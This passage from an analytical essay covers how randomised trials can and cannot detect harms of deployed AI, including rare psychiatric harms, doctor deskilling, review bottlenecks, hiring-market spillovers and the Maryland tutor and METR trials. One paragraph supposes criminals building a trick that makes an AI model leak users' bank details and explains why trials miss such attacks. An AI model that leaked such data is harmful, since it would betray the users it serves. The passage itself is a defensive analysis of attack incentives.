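of including at least one case. For that chance to reach 95%, n must be ln 0.05/ln(1 − p), which is close to 3/p when p is small. A harm that strikes one user in 1,000 therefore calls for about 3,000 users.

One case is enough to raise the alarm if the harm almost never happens otherwise. But psychosis, suicide attempts and missed cancers all happen without AI, so researchers have to show that they are more frequent with it. If p₀ is the rate in the comparison group and p₁ the rate among users, a trial with 80% power at the 5% level needs

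n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)]/(p₁ − p₀)²

people in each group. To detect a doubling from one in 1,000 to two in 1,000, it needs about 23,500. Even then, the researchers would be comparing only about 47 cases with 24.

Trials of this size are possible where an institution already sees enough people. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to breast screening with AI support or to the usual reading by two doctors. Sweden was going to screen these women anyway, so the researchers only had to change how the images were read. AI might have missed tumours that then surfaced before the next screening. Cancers surfaced in that interval in 1.55 women per 1,000 with AI and 1.76 without it, and the confidence interval makes an increase of more than 18% unlikely. None of the trial's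 published analyses measured deaths from breast cancer.

A trial of a companion chatbot may need thousands of users to detect rare psychiatric harms. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week 0.07% of ChatGPT's users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. If these were the rates without the chatbot, researchers would need 4,300 users for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of possible psychosis or mania in a week, and 33,600 users in each group to detect a doubling. For suicidal planning or intent, they would need 2,000 users to see a case and 15,700 in each group to detect a doubling. A longer trial would find more cases only as more participants fell ill.

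Smaller increases are much harder to detect and can still affect many people. If a chatbot raised the weekly share of users who show signs of psychosis or mania by a fifth, from 0.058% to 0.07%, it would account for about 93,000 of the 560,000 people showing such signs each week on a service with 800 million weekly users. A trial would need about 740,000 people in each group to detect that difference.

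Without a comparison group, OpenAI's estimates can't show whether ChatGPT causes any of these cases, since people who are already ill may turn to a chatbot. The counts are also uncertain because OpenAI detects possible signs in messages and doesn't diagnose anyone. It warns that catching enough of the real cases means accepting some false alarms. Suppose 20 of every 100,000 users had genuine signs, and the system caught them all but wrongly flagged 0.05% of everyone else. It would flag about 70 people, 50 of them by mistake, which would match OpenAI's estimate of 0.07%.

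In the same announcement, OpenAI reports that an updated model gave 65% to 80% fewer replies that fell short of the company's guidelines on mental health, suicide and emotional reliance. This measures the model's replies, so it doesn't show whether fewer users became ill.

Medical research has not settled the question either. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, describe the existing evidence as mostly case reports, viewpoints and simulated experiments. They searched the health records of a large American medical centre, but this method could find only patients who sought care and whose notes mention a chatbot. *Characterizing the spiral*, a review of delusions linked to AI, finds that no reported case shows that the chatbot caused the delusion. The chatbot may have triggered a delusion, amplified it, or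 become part of one that was already developing.

### Do doctors lose their skill?

A 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* seemed to show that experienced doctors got worse at their work after AI was introduced. The doctors were 19 endoscopists at four Polish centres. Endoscopists examine the bowel with a camera, and one of their main tasks is to find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. At the end of 2021, the centres introduced AI that points out possible growths, and from then on examinations were randomly assigned to use it or not, according to The Hospitalist.

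Budzyń's team looked only at examinations done without AI. By Sánchez's account, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before AI was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 examinations afterwards. If every examination is treated as independent, the margin of error puts this six-point fall between about 1.5 and 10.5 points. The true range may be wider, because the same 19 doctors performed all the examinations.

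A bigger problem is that the study did not randomly assign examinations to the periods before and after AI was introduced. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London points out that the total number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The doctors may have been more tired or rushed in the later period. Osmani also doubts that doctors with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suspects that they had only changed their habits. A change of habit would have the same result for a patient examined without AI, but it would be easier to reverse than a lost skill.

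In a reply to the study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) interpret the results more favourably. A doctor with a reliable tool may spend less effort on spotting growths and more on exposing the whole lining of the bowel or deciding what to do next. They consider this safe only if hospitals preserve the skills that doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. They want hospitals to measure doctors' performance separately with and without AI, and to schedule regular practice with it switched off. In their own reply, Budzyń and colleagues call the study "hypothesis-generating" and ask for rigorous trials.

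A Norwegian study has since found no loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. They counted the colonoscopies in which doctors found at least one growth of 5 mm or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
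|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The Polish doctors were still using AI in other examinations when researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade after doctors stop using AI. The Norwegian result is also too imprecise to rule out a fall from 28.3% to about 23% among experienced doctors, which would be nearly as large as the Polish one. The inexperienced doctors had more than a year of additional practice by the last phase, which could have hidden a loss of skill, and three of them performed 25 or fewer examinations in that phase.

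Random assignment of patients, as in the Polish centres, can conceal a loss of skill, because the same doctors treat both groups. For example, doctors might find growths in 30% of patients before AI arrives, and a year later in 29% of patients with AI and 24% without. The trial would show a gain of five percentage points from AI, even though doctors find growths less often in both groups than before. Budzyń and colleagues raise this possibility, and suggest that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI for this reason.

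To measure how much skill doctors lose by working with AI, researchers would have to randomise doctors or hospitals instead of patients, and test every doctor without AI at regular intervals. A year or two might be enough for doctors who already have the skill. Researchers would need much longer to learn what happens to trainees who have never worked without AI.

### Faster coding and crowded reviews

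Loss of skill affects the people who use the system, but in an office some of the harm may fall on their colleagues. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a goal of using AI to double engineers' productivity within a year. The measure was the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) that each engineer got merged into the company's software. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, output per developer was 2.09 times its earlier level.

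Other engineers had to review these changes. Pull requests had grown to 3.1 times their early 2025 number, but the number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

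The lighter review has done no visible damage so far. The share of changes made to undo earlier ones fell slightly, and the researchers found no sudden drop in quality. But these short-term measures can miss defects, outages and code that is hard to maintain. Developers also learn from reviewing each other's work, and the company's measure of success doesn't include that learning.

Comparing developers who use AI with those who don't would not reveal the crowding, because both groups send their work to the same reviewers. He and colleagues had a related difficulty measuring the benefit. They compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with the output of colleagues whose use had not changed, and estimated that AI raised output about 1.5 times. The rest of the increase reached all developers at once in early 2026. AI may have caused it, for instance through automated review,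 but it affected everyone in the company, so no one could serve as a comparison.

Bottlenecks of this kind seem to be common in software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. With the full range of AI tools, developers recorded 180% more changes to their code, worked on 50% more projects and released 30% more software. The number of new apps rose in four large app marketplaces, sharply in two, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase.

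Demirer and colleagues explain the gap with a production model in which code is of little use until someone has tested, reviewed and released it. For one stage, with equal weight on code C and human effort H, finished output is

Y = (½C^−3 + ½H^−3)^(−1/3).

The exponent of −3 corresponds to their estimate of 0.25 for the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. If both inputs start at 1, doubling the code raises output by 21%, and no amount of code raises it by more than 26%. A company that measured only the amount of code would expect a much larger gain in output. Their full model chains several such stages together.

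A smaller benefit than expected becomes a harm if reviewers approve dangerous code or users can no longer find the good apps among the bad. The share of new apps that fail to reach even a modest audience has risen, but Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether those apps are poor or hard to find.

### When every applicant has a good cover letter

A hiring market shows more clearly how one user's gain can be another person's loss. On Freelancer.com, employers post short jobs and workers apply with a price and a cover letter. In April 2023, the website gave its higher-paying members a tool that writes a cover letter for each job with one click. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) examines more than five million applications from the months before and after the tool's launch.

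Workers who got access to the tool wrote letters that matched the job description more closely, and employers contacted them 5.2% more often, although that increase is not robust. Over the same period, the link between a well-matched letter and a reply from the employer weakened by 52%. Employers could not tell which letters were written with the tool, so workers who wrote careful letters without it also benefited less from the effort.

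Employers relied more on workers' reputation scores instead, which reward past work on the website and may put newcomers at a disadvantage. Cui and colleagues found no change in the total number of people hired, so some of the extra replies to workers with the tool would probably otherwise have gone to other workers. OpenAI released GPT-4 a month before the website's tool appeared, so the tool may not explain the whole change in the value of letters.

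*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) uses data from the same website to simulate a market in which letters reveal nothing about the writer. In the simulation, employers hired the ablest fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. This is an extreme case and was not observed in practice, but in such a market the losers would be able workers who charge more and can no longer prove that they are worth it.

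### Why ordinary randomisation fails, and what works instead

An individually randomised trial assumes that one person's treatment doesn't affect another person's result. In a hiring market, it usually does. Let s be the share of applicants who have an AI writing tool, μ the rate at which employers reply when nobody has it, τ the advantage of having it over a rival who doesn't, and c the loss that each applicant would suffer if everyone had it. In the simplest case,

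users' reply rate = μ + τ − cs,
non-users' reply rate = μ − cs.

The difference in reply rates between applicants with and without the tool is τ, whatever share of applicants has it. But giving the tool to everyone changes the reply rate by only τ − c, where c is how much other applicants' use of the tool lowers each applicant's rate when everyone has it. Suppose the reply rate when nobody has the tool, μ, is 20%, and τ and c are both 8 points. A trial that gives the tool to half the applicants finds reply rates of 24% with it and 16% without it, a gain of 8 points. Once everyone has the tool, the rate is 20% again. If c is larger than τ, the trial still shows a benefit, even though giving everyone the tool leaves them all worse off.

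This bias can be large. *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Pricing Experiments* (2020) compared two versions of an experiment on Airbnb, a home rental website. One randomly assigned individual listings, and the other randomly assigned clusters of similar listings. The comparison suggested that bias made up 32.6% of the effect estimated from individual listings. When a price change wins a booking for one home, a similar home in the comparison group may lose it, so the experiment counts the same booking twice.

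Assigning whole towns or firms reduces spillover between groups, because most of the people who compete or work together are then in the same group. A software company with AI would send its extra code to its own reviewers, and researchers could compare its delays and defects with those of a company without AI. The units must be large enough to contain the spillover, and a website whose workers live all over the world doesn't divide naturally into such units. Large units also require more participants. If each town has 1,000 users and even 0.1% of the variation in a rare harm lies between towns, the number of people needed in each group roughly doubles, from 23,500 to 47,000, or 47 towns.

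Researchers who also vary the share of people treated can measure the spillover itself. In *Do Labor Market Policies have Displacement Effects?* (2013), Crépon, Duflo and colleagues tested a French scheme that helped young, educated people find jobs. They drew lots in each of 235 local labour markets to decide whether 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of eligible job seekers would be offered help, and then drew lots among the people. Three comparisons answer different questions:

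| Comparison | What it estimates |
|---|---|
| People with and without help in the same town | The advantage over a local rival |
| People without help in treated towns and people in towns with no help at all | The harm or benefit to others |
| Everyone in fully treated towns and everyone in towns with no help | The effect of offering help to all |

After eight months, young people in the programme were more likely to have a stable job than those outside it. But Crépon and colleagues found that these gains did not last and came partly at the expense of other job seekers, particularly where jobs were scarce. They concluded that the programme had very little net benefit. A trial within a single town would have made it look like a success. Crépon and colleagues' design would also suit a trial of an AI writing tool, provided that most applicants in each area competed with each other.

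Another option is a stepped rollout, which gives the system to whole regions at different times, preferably in random order, as in a stepped-wedge trial. California cut class sizes one grade at a time, though not in random order. Gilraine and colleagues used the differences in timing to detect that students moved from private to public schools, which helped raise scores. They also found that house prices rose where schools had taken part. Spillovers can therefore make a trial underestimate a benefit as well as a harm.

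A region-by-region rollout allows a comparison only until the last region gets the system, so it has to be slow enough for the harm to appear before then. The comparison also fails if people in the waiting regions get a similar product elsewhere. This is already a problem in software, where Demirer and colleagues matched each AI user with a similar developer from a year earlier because so many apparent non-users were probably using AI privately. Researchers testing general chatbots may no longer be able to find a town where people don't already use them.

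### How people adapt to a common system

Even whole-town trials miss reactions that occur only when a system is common everywhere. When few workers on Freelancer.com could generate a good cover letter, employers had no reason to distrust one. Once an AI tool for writing them was available, employers paid less attention to letters within the first month, and those who had hired recently adjusted the most. A trial with a few hundred applicants would not have changed employers' habits, so it would have measured the value of an AI letter to employers who still trusted letters.

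Users also take time to change. At the software company, developers' output rose by about 12% when they first used AI and kept rising as they used it more, so a trial of a month or two would have underestimated both the extra output and the burden on reviewers. Late in the study, the company also began to let AI approve some code changes without a human. Results from a trial that began with careful human reviewers would be weak evidence about the safety of AI-written code after that decision.

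Criminals have more reason to attack an AI system when it has more users. Suppose a trick that makes an AI assistant reveal its user's bank details costs $50,000 to develop, works on one user in 100,000, and earns $500 each time it succeeds. A criminal could expect to earn $25 from a trial with 5,000 users and $500,000 from a product with 100 million. The trial would therefore probably record no attacks, however vulnerable the assistant was. Rao and colleagues note that a deployed system's servers, tools and users give attackers many points of entry. Red teams can look for these weaknesses before release, but they can't predict which ones criminals will find most profitable three years later.

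### What is left for monitoring

No trial before release can show how people will respond to a system that everyone has, what a decade of use will do to a profession, or how the system will interact with products that don't exist yet. It will also miss harms too rare to appear in a sample of practical size. A longer trial would reveal some of these harms, but it would delay a possibly useful system for years, and no trial could run long enough to reveal them all. These limits are a good reason to monitor systems after release, but not to skip the trial, because monitoring alone seldom shows what caused a common problem.

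A developer can keep a comparison group after release by withholding a new feature from a random share of users. If a chatbot with 100 million users gives long-term memory to all but 1% of them, the comparison group has a million people. That is enough to detect a 20% increase in signs of psychosis or mania, which no trial before release could realistically do. The comparison measures only the effect of the feature, not of the chatbot as a whole. It also doesn't solve the problem of spillovers, because the 1% live and work among the other 99%.

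Detecting spillovers requires monitoring the market or the profession as well as the product. Rao and colleagues confine their study of monitoring to AI systems and whatever interacts with them directly, and leave out broader economic trends. A developer could follow that approach thoroughly and still miss that newcomers were finding it harder to get hired. Websites, hospitals and employers hold the relevant records, and they need to start keeping them before the system is deployed. The Polish centres could detect a fall in unaided performance only because they knew how often their doctors had found growths before they started using AI.

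## Whether a field trial can give a clear answer in time

Staff at the University of Maryland built an AI study assistant. Before offering it to all 40,000 students, the provost, Jennifer King Rice, asked researchers to test it in real courses, as advocates of field trials recommend. The trial ran in the autumn of 2025. A year later the university knew that few students had used the assistant, but not whether it had lowered anyone's grades.

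### Maryland's study assistant

The assistant runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o and is built into the website where students find their readings and hand in their work. When a student asks a question, the software finds relevant passages in materials the instructor selected and passes them to the model. Instructors can choose a tutor mode, in which the assistant guides the student towards an answer. Otherwise it gives the answer.

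Liu and colleagues grouped 30 instructors into blocks that taught the same course or similar ones, then randomly assigned the assistant within each block. Fifteen instructors got the assistant and 15 taught as usual, Barshay reported. The 30 instructors had 2,379 students, in subjects ranging from English to biology. Instructors with the assistant received guides, suggested talking points and a weekly email showing how much their students used it. Use was optional for students.

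Final grades were 0.29 SD lower in the classes with the assistant (P < 0.10, short of the usual 0.05 threshold). The gap was 0.37 SD in blocks where the instructors taught exactly the same course. The abstract of the October working paper, *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement* (2026), gives only the 0.37 SD figure, but a version circulating by December gives both.

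Students with the assistant were also less active on the course website. In the matched courses, they viewed fewer pages (by 0.37 SD), visited on fewer days (0.51 SD) and participated much less in quizzes, discussions and assignments (0.90 SD). The estimated loss in grades was more than twice as large among first-generation students, whose parents did not go to college, as among other students. Liu and colleagues found little evidence of other differences between groups of students.

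In *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, Bartanen (2026) reports that only about 15% of the students who had the assistant ever used it. About 40% of those users opened it for a single session, and most of the use came from one or two science and mathematics courses. Nearly three quarters of requests were for information, explanations or solutions, 11% were for practice or test preparation, and fewer than 1% were for feedback on the student's own work. Only two instructors had the tutor mode switched on at the end of the term.

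### Could so few users account for the loss?

Bartanen, an education professor, praises the trial's ambition but thinks readers could reasonably dismiss its main findings. When hardly anyone uses a tool, researchers should expect an average effect close to zero. Bartanen also objects to the word "tutoring" for a chatbot that mostly answered one-off questions.

The arithmetic supports the first objection. If the assistant affected only the students who used it, the effect on each user is the average effect divided by take-up:

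−0.29/0.15 ≈ −1.9 SD.

A loss of that size would move a student from the middle of the class to the bottom 3%, in many cases after one session with a chatbot. In the Turkish trial, pupils who used an unrestricted chatbot in four lessons lost 0.19 SD. If Maryland's users had lost as much, the average loss would have been 0.15 × 0.19 ≈ 0.03 SD. To detect that reliably, researchers would need two groups of about 19,000 students, together nearly the whole university, even if they could assign students individually.

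So either the assistant did not cause most of the measured loss, or its presence in a course harmed students who never opened it. Liu and colleagues propose something closer to the second possibility. Bartanen quotes them as saying that readers must take into account "the broader AI environment in the university and society". *Students Got an AI Tutor Built for Their Class*, a pseudonymous commentary (L O L G O P, 2026), reports that grades fell among non-users too, and that the assistant may have made AI seem expected or permitted. A student who got that impression could have gone home and asked ChatGPT to write the assignment. The researchers told Palmer that students had other AI tools of their own.

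This could have happened, but the offer would have had to change students' habits a great deal. In the Chinese county that Strömberg and colleagues studied, pupils who took up AI lost 0.84 SD in mathematics. If private use of AI did as much damage in Maryland, the offer would have had to get about 35% of the students to use AI when they otherwise would not have. If each new user lost only 0.19 SD, as in Turkey, even getting every student in the class to start using AI would not have been enough.

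Differences between instructors could also explain the fall among non-users. Everyone in a class has the same instructor, and a strict marker lowers the grades of users and non-users alike. Participation on the website also depends on the instructor, since a class with ten online quizzes will record more of it than a class with two. Random assignment evens out such differences only when there are many instructors.

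### Thirty instructors and 2,379 students

Each instructor in the trial had about 79 students. Suppose that 10% of the variation in grades lies between instructors and the rest between students of the same instructor. The formula for cluster randomisation then gives an effective sample of

2,379/[1 + (79 − 1) × 0.1] ≈ 270.

The trial was therefore about as informative as one with 270 students assigned individually, which has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if it is 0.34 SD or larger. Bigger classes would hardly have helped, because the effective sample could not have exceeded 30/0.1 = 300 however many students each instructor taught. Detecting an effect of 0.06 SD would take about 970 instructors and 77,000 students, or fewer if researchers adjust for students' earlier grades.

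Judging by the published P value, the trial was probably less precise than this. If the P value is between 0.05 and 0.10, the standard error is roughly 0.15 to 0.18 SD. The data are then compatible with anything from a loss of about 0.6 SD to no effect, or perhaps a gain of 0.05 SD. Differences in how strictly instructors mark could easily produce a standard error that large.

That range is too wide to establish harm, but it makes a sizeable average benefit unlikely, and a benefit was the reason for offering the assistant to everyone. Rice decided to hold back the wider release. "Rather than simply turning this on, we need to better understand what's needed," the provost told Palmer. This was a sensible decision even if Bartanen is right not to believe the harm is real, because the university had learned that most students would ignore the assistant and had no evidence that the rest would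 benefit. The trial was much less useful for deciding whether first-generation students need protection from such tools. The estimate of their larger loss is based on the same 30 instructors, and a difference between two groups is harder to estimate than an average.

One detail of the trial remains unexplained. Clark, Engelberg and colleagues (2026), in *AI, AI Everywhere, and Not a Chance to Think*, a conference presentation by Maryland staff, describe a study of more than 40 instructors and 3,000 students. The paper has 30 and 2,379. There may be an innocent reason, such as courses that had no suitable match. But if instructors withdrew after the draw because they disliked the result, the two groups may have differed from the start. (Rice and several of the presenters are also authors of the paper, although a study that finds its sponsor's product harmful is an unlikely case of bias in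 the product's favour.)

A second trial could separate the explanations, but it would need more than 30 instructors. Some classes would get the assistant, some would get only a statement that AI is allowed, and the rest would get neither. If the signal that AI is allowed lowers grades, they should fall in both of the first two groups. A common exam, marked by people who don't know which classes had the assistant, would remove differences in marking, and a survey could ask about private use of ChatGPT.

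### When a large trial is still too small

Education researchers have long struggled with imprecise trials, including trials much larger than Maryland's. *Rigorous Large-Scale Educational RCTs are Often Uninformative* (Lortie-Forgues and Inglis, 2019) reanalysed 141 school trials commissioned by two funders, one in England and one in the United States. The average effect was 0.06 SD, and the confidence intervals were 0.30 SD wide on average. A typical trial's result was therefore consistent with anything from a 0.09 SD drop in scores to a 0.21 SD gain. Maryland's interval was about twice as wide.

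Lortie-Forgues and Inglis also calculated a Bayes factor for each trial, which compares how well the data fit two hypotheses, that the programme works and that it does nothing. A factor of 10 would be strong evidence that it works, and a factor of 0.1 would be equally strong evidence that it does nothing. The median was 0.56, meaning the data were 1.8 times as likely if the programme did nothing, which is too weak to settle whether it worked. By their definition, 40% of the trials were uninformative, a figure they corrected from the 57% they first published.

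The English funder, the Education Endowment Foundation (EEF), had paid for 82 of the 141 trials. Its head of evaluation, Nevill, replied to the criticism in *How do we make EEF trials as informative as possible?*, arguing that a trial produces more than a headline score. Researchers also learn what a programme costs, whether teachers deliver it as planned and what the comparison schools were doing. The last of these matters because the comparison is usually with whatever schools already do, so a result of zero can mean that two good methods work equally well. And if a popular programme is not much better than ordinary teaching, schools have learned to be wary of large promises.

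Nevill largely concedes the point about precision but doubts that much larger trials would be worthwhile. A trial that could reliably detect an effect of 0.05 SD would need more than 800 schools. The EEF could afford very few trials of that size, programmes would struggle to deliver in so many schools at once, and an expensive programme with such a small benefit might not be worth buying anyway. The EEF prefers to run more trials of moderate size and combine their results.

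This policy is reasonable for a charity looking for programmes to fund, but it is less reassuring when the concern is harm. A school can ignore a costly programme that raises scores by 0.05 SD, but a free chatbot that lowers them by the same amount may reach millions of pupils without anyone deciding to buy it, and a trial of ordinary size will probably miss the loss. The lesson about the wider value of a trial still applies, as in Maryland, where the usage records were more informative than the grades.

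### Programmers who would not work without AI

Even a precise answer may come too late. Maryland's results appeared about nine months after the term ended, and by then OpenAI had replaced GPT-4o with several newer models. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures the abilities of AI systems, has described its attempt to keep such a result up to date.

Its first trial ran between February and June 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers, according to Fortune. The developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. They expected AI to shorten their work by 24% and afterwards believed it had shortened it by 20%, but the tasks with AI took 19% longer.

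In August 2025 METR began a second trial with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks.

| Developers | Period | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial | February to June 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Second trial, ten who returned | From August 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Second trial, 47 new recruits | From August 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

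Neither of the later estimates rules out that AI made no difference. METR believes both are probably too low, because the people and tasks that benefit most from AI were missing. More developers than before declined to take part, because they would have had to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably led more of them to decline.

Between 30% and 50% of those who did join told METR that they had not submitted certain tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20. Another submitted tasks but completed none of those that had to be done without AI.

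A trial will underestimate the time AI saves if developers withhold the tasks where it helps most. Suppose AI saves 10% of the time on half of a developer's tasks and 50% on the other half, for an average of 30%. If the developer withholds half of the second group, the trial will find an average saving of about 23%. If the developer withholds the whole group, it will find 10%. Random assignment cannot correct this, because only the tasks that people submit are randomized.

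The hours spent on a task became harder to measure because developers now often start an AI agent on one task and work on another while they wait. Some also said that the quality of their finished work, such as how many tests or how much documentation they wrote, differed depending on whether they had AI, so comparing hours alone could mislead.

METR concluded in February 2026 that AI was probably speeding developers up more than it had a year earlier, but that its data were very weak evidence of how much. The 2025 result was soon out of date as a guide to AI coding tools. In the software company that He and colleagues followed, AI raised developers' output by a factor of about 1.5.

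The first trial's finding that developers misjudged whether AI made them faster or slower has stayed relevant for longer, because a new model does not make people better at such judgements. For this reason, METR is still cautious about reports of very large speed-ups. A trial's findings about how people behave may remain useful after the product it tested is no longer in use.

The same kind of refusal could distort research on dependence. People who rely most on a chatbot are the least likely to accept a month without it, so a trial that asks participants to stop using AI may recruit mainly people who can easily stop.

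### When the model and the comparison group change

Paskov and colleagues heard about many of the same difficulties in their 16 interviews. They sorted them into nine problems, most of them familiar in other fields, and judged only one to be specific to language models, which is that the model can change during a study without anyone telling the researchers. One interviewee's team had planned a cybersecurity experiment around a public model that would run code for its users. The model then began to refuse more requests, although its name stayed the same, and the team could not access the earlier version.

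If the AI is updated during a trial and everyone using it gets the new version on the same day, the comparison with people who have no AI is still fair, but the result describes a changing product. If some participants get the update before others, the researchers are mixing two treatments and may not know who had which. Both problems are more likely in a long trial than in a laboratory study that lasts an afternoon.

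The comparison group is just as hard to hold steady. An interviewee pointed out that patients in a drug trial who don't receive the drug will probably be unable to get it elsewhere, whereas anyone can open a chatbot. If a share a of the treated group and a share b of the comparison group use AI, and each user is affected equally, the trial measures only

(a − b) × the effect of using AI.

If 80% of the treated group and none of the comparison group use AI, the measured difference between the groups is 80% of the effect of using it. If half of the comparison group also uses AI, the difference falls to 30% of the effect, and researchers need about seven times as many participants to detect it. A harmful system could pass such a trial because the comparison group had suffered much of the same harm.

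Whether this counts as contamination depends on the question the trial is meant to answer. Maryland had to decide whether to add its own assistant for students who could already use ChatGPT, so a comparison group with ChatGPT was appropriate. The same trial provides very little evidence on whether students would be better off without AI. Interviewees therefore asked researchers to state exactly what their comparison group had.

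Most ways of keeping the groups apart make a study less like ordinary life. Researchers can lend participants restricted laptops, block websites, keep the groups in different places or schedule them at different times. They can also offer an amnesty at the end, when people can admit without penalty that they used AI. An amnesty costs little and suits a long trial, but leaving the people who admit to using AI out of the analysis creates a new problem, because they may have been struggling more than the rest. It is safer to keep them in their original groups and use their answers to estimate a and b.

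Users change too, so a trial's results can go out of date even if the software is frozen. One interviewee expected a complete novice to gain little from AI at first and perhaps a great deal after six months of practice. Repeating the trial for a new model is also harder than rerunning a benchmark, because it requires recruiting new people.

### Ways to get an answer sooner

The most direct remedy for silent updates is to keep the same version throughout the trial. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends this, and several of the people Paskov and colleagues interviewed want developers to guarantee that a numbered version will stay available until a study ends. Researchers would then know which version they had tested. But a fixed version can't receive improvements, including repairs to dangerous faults, and the developer may no longer sell it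 by the time the results arrive.

When a developer changes a model, quick tests of the behaviour that mattered in an earlier trial could show whether its result is still likely to apply. The Turkish results suggest that a tutor does less harm if it withholds full solutions. Testers could put a few thousand of pupils' old questions to the new version and count how often it gives the full solution. If the rate has risen from, say, 1% to 20%, the old trial is no longer good evidence of safety. If it is still 1%, the old result probably holds, unless pupils have learned to use the tutor differently.

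Researchers could also test a class of tools instead of a single product. The trial across 19 universities did something like this, because instructors there designed their own tools. A result for a class stays useful longer than one for a single product, but it can hide bad tools within the class. Suppose one type of tutor raises scores by 0.05 SD on average, and the effects of individual tutors vary with a standard deviation of 0.10 SD. If the effects follow a bell curve, about 31% of these tutors lower scores, so a school that bought one based on the average would be taking a considerable risk.

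How well the approach works therefore depends on how the researchers define the class. The two Turkish chatbots used the same model but had very different effects, so "tutors that run on GPT-4" would be a poor class. "Tutors that give hints and withhold solutions" is probably a better one, but checking that would take trials of several such tutors. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* advises readers to treat a single study as evidence about one configuration only.

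In an adaptive trial, the organisers plan for change by deciding in advance when they will look at the data and how they will respond, such as by stopping because of harm, dropping the worst version or adding a new one. The Maryland organisers could have used the weekly usage figures in this way. If fewer than a fifth of students had opened the assistant by the end of the first month, for instance, they could have chosen half of the treated classes at random for a lesson on how to study with it. They would then have learned whether the lesson increased use, though with only 15 treated instructors they could have measured little else.

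If researchers check a trial's data five times at equal intervals and stop as soon as a result is significant at the 5% level, the risk of a false positive rises from 5% to about 14%. To keep it at 5%, they must require a P value below about 0.016 at each check. Changing the model during a trial makes the estimate for each version less precise. If three successive models each get a third of the participants, the standard error for each is about 1.7 times as large as it would be with a single model. Organisers can combine the three to estimate the effect of the product as it evolved, which may be more useful to a school that buys a subscription.

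None of this speeds up a trial whose only outcome is a grade at the end of term. Faster measures, such as a short unaided quiz every two weeks, would give the organisers earlier results. The short cycles of testing and revision that Alicea and McCormick propose rely on measures like these. They are better at detecting harm than at ruling it out. A clear loss after four weeks would be a good reason to stop a trial. But in the Chinese county, the fall in exam scores took about six months to reach its full size, so finding no loss after four weeks would give little reason to end the trial early and release the product.

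A larger trial need not take longer if more participants are enrolled at once. About 32 trials like Maryland's, run in the same term at different universities with the same outcome measure, would include the 970 instructors needed to detect an average effect of 0.06 SD. Finding that many willing universities would be difficult for a team of academics, but easier for a company already releasing its product to thousands of classes in phases. One person Paskov and colleagues interviewed thought that an experiment would add little to the cost in that case.

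A trial in 800 schools, Nevill's figure, is very expensive for a charity that has to pay for training and staff in every school. But an AI company can supply software to 400 schools and ask another 400 to wait a year, and in many places the schools already hold the exam results. The company would still have to persuade the waiting schools not to buy a rival's product in the meantime, and agree to publish the results even if its next model is already on sale.

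## Whether it is ethical to experiment on users, pupils and patients

A company that gives an AI tutor to 400 schools and asks another 400 to wait a year is experimenting on children. Many people think this is wrong in itself because it uses the pupils to find something out. Defenders of trials reply that a company that gives the tutor to all 800 schools at once is also experimenting, on twice as many children, and learns less because it has no comparison group. If the tutor lowers grades, the trial harms pupils in 400 schools for a year, while the full release harms pupils in all 800, probably for longer, because a fall in grades alone would not show that the tutor was responsible.

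This reply is effective against objectors who would otherwise accept the release. But a parent who thinks no school should have the tutor yet can consistently object to both the trial and the release.

### Consent, review boards and equipoise

The rules on human experiments grew out of abuses such as the Tuskegee study, in which US government researchers left hundreds of Black men with syphilis untreated for decades to observe the disease. Researchers must now normally obtain informed consent: participants learn the study's purpose, risks and alternatives, agree freely and can leave at any time. A review board must also approve the plan and judge whether the risks are reasonable given what researchers may learn.

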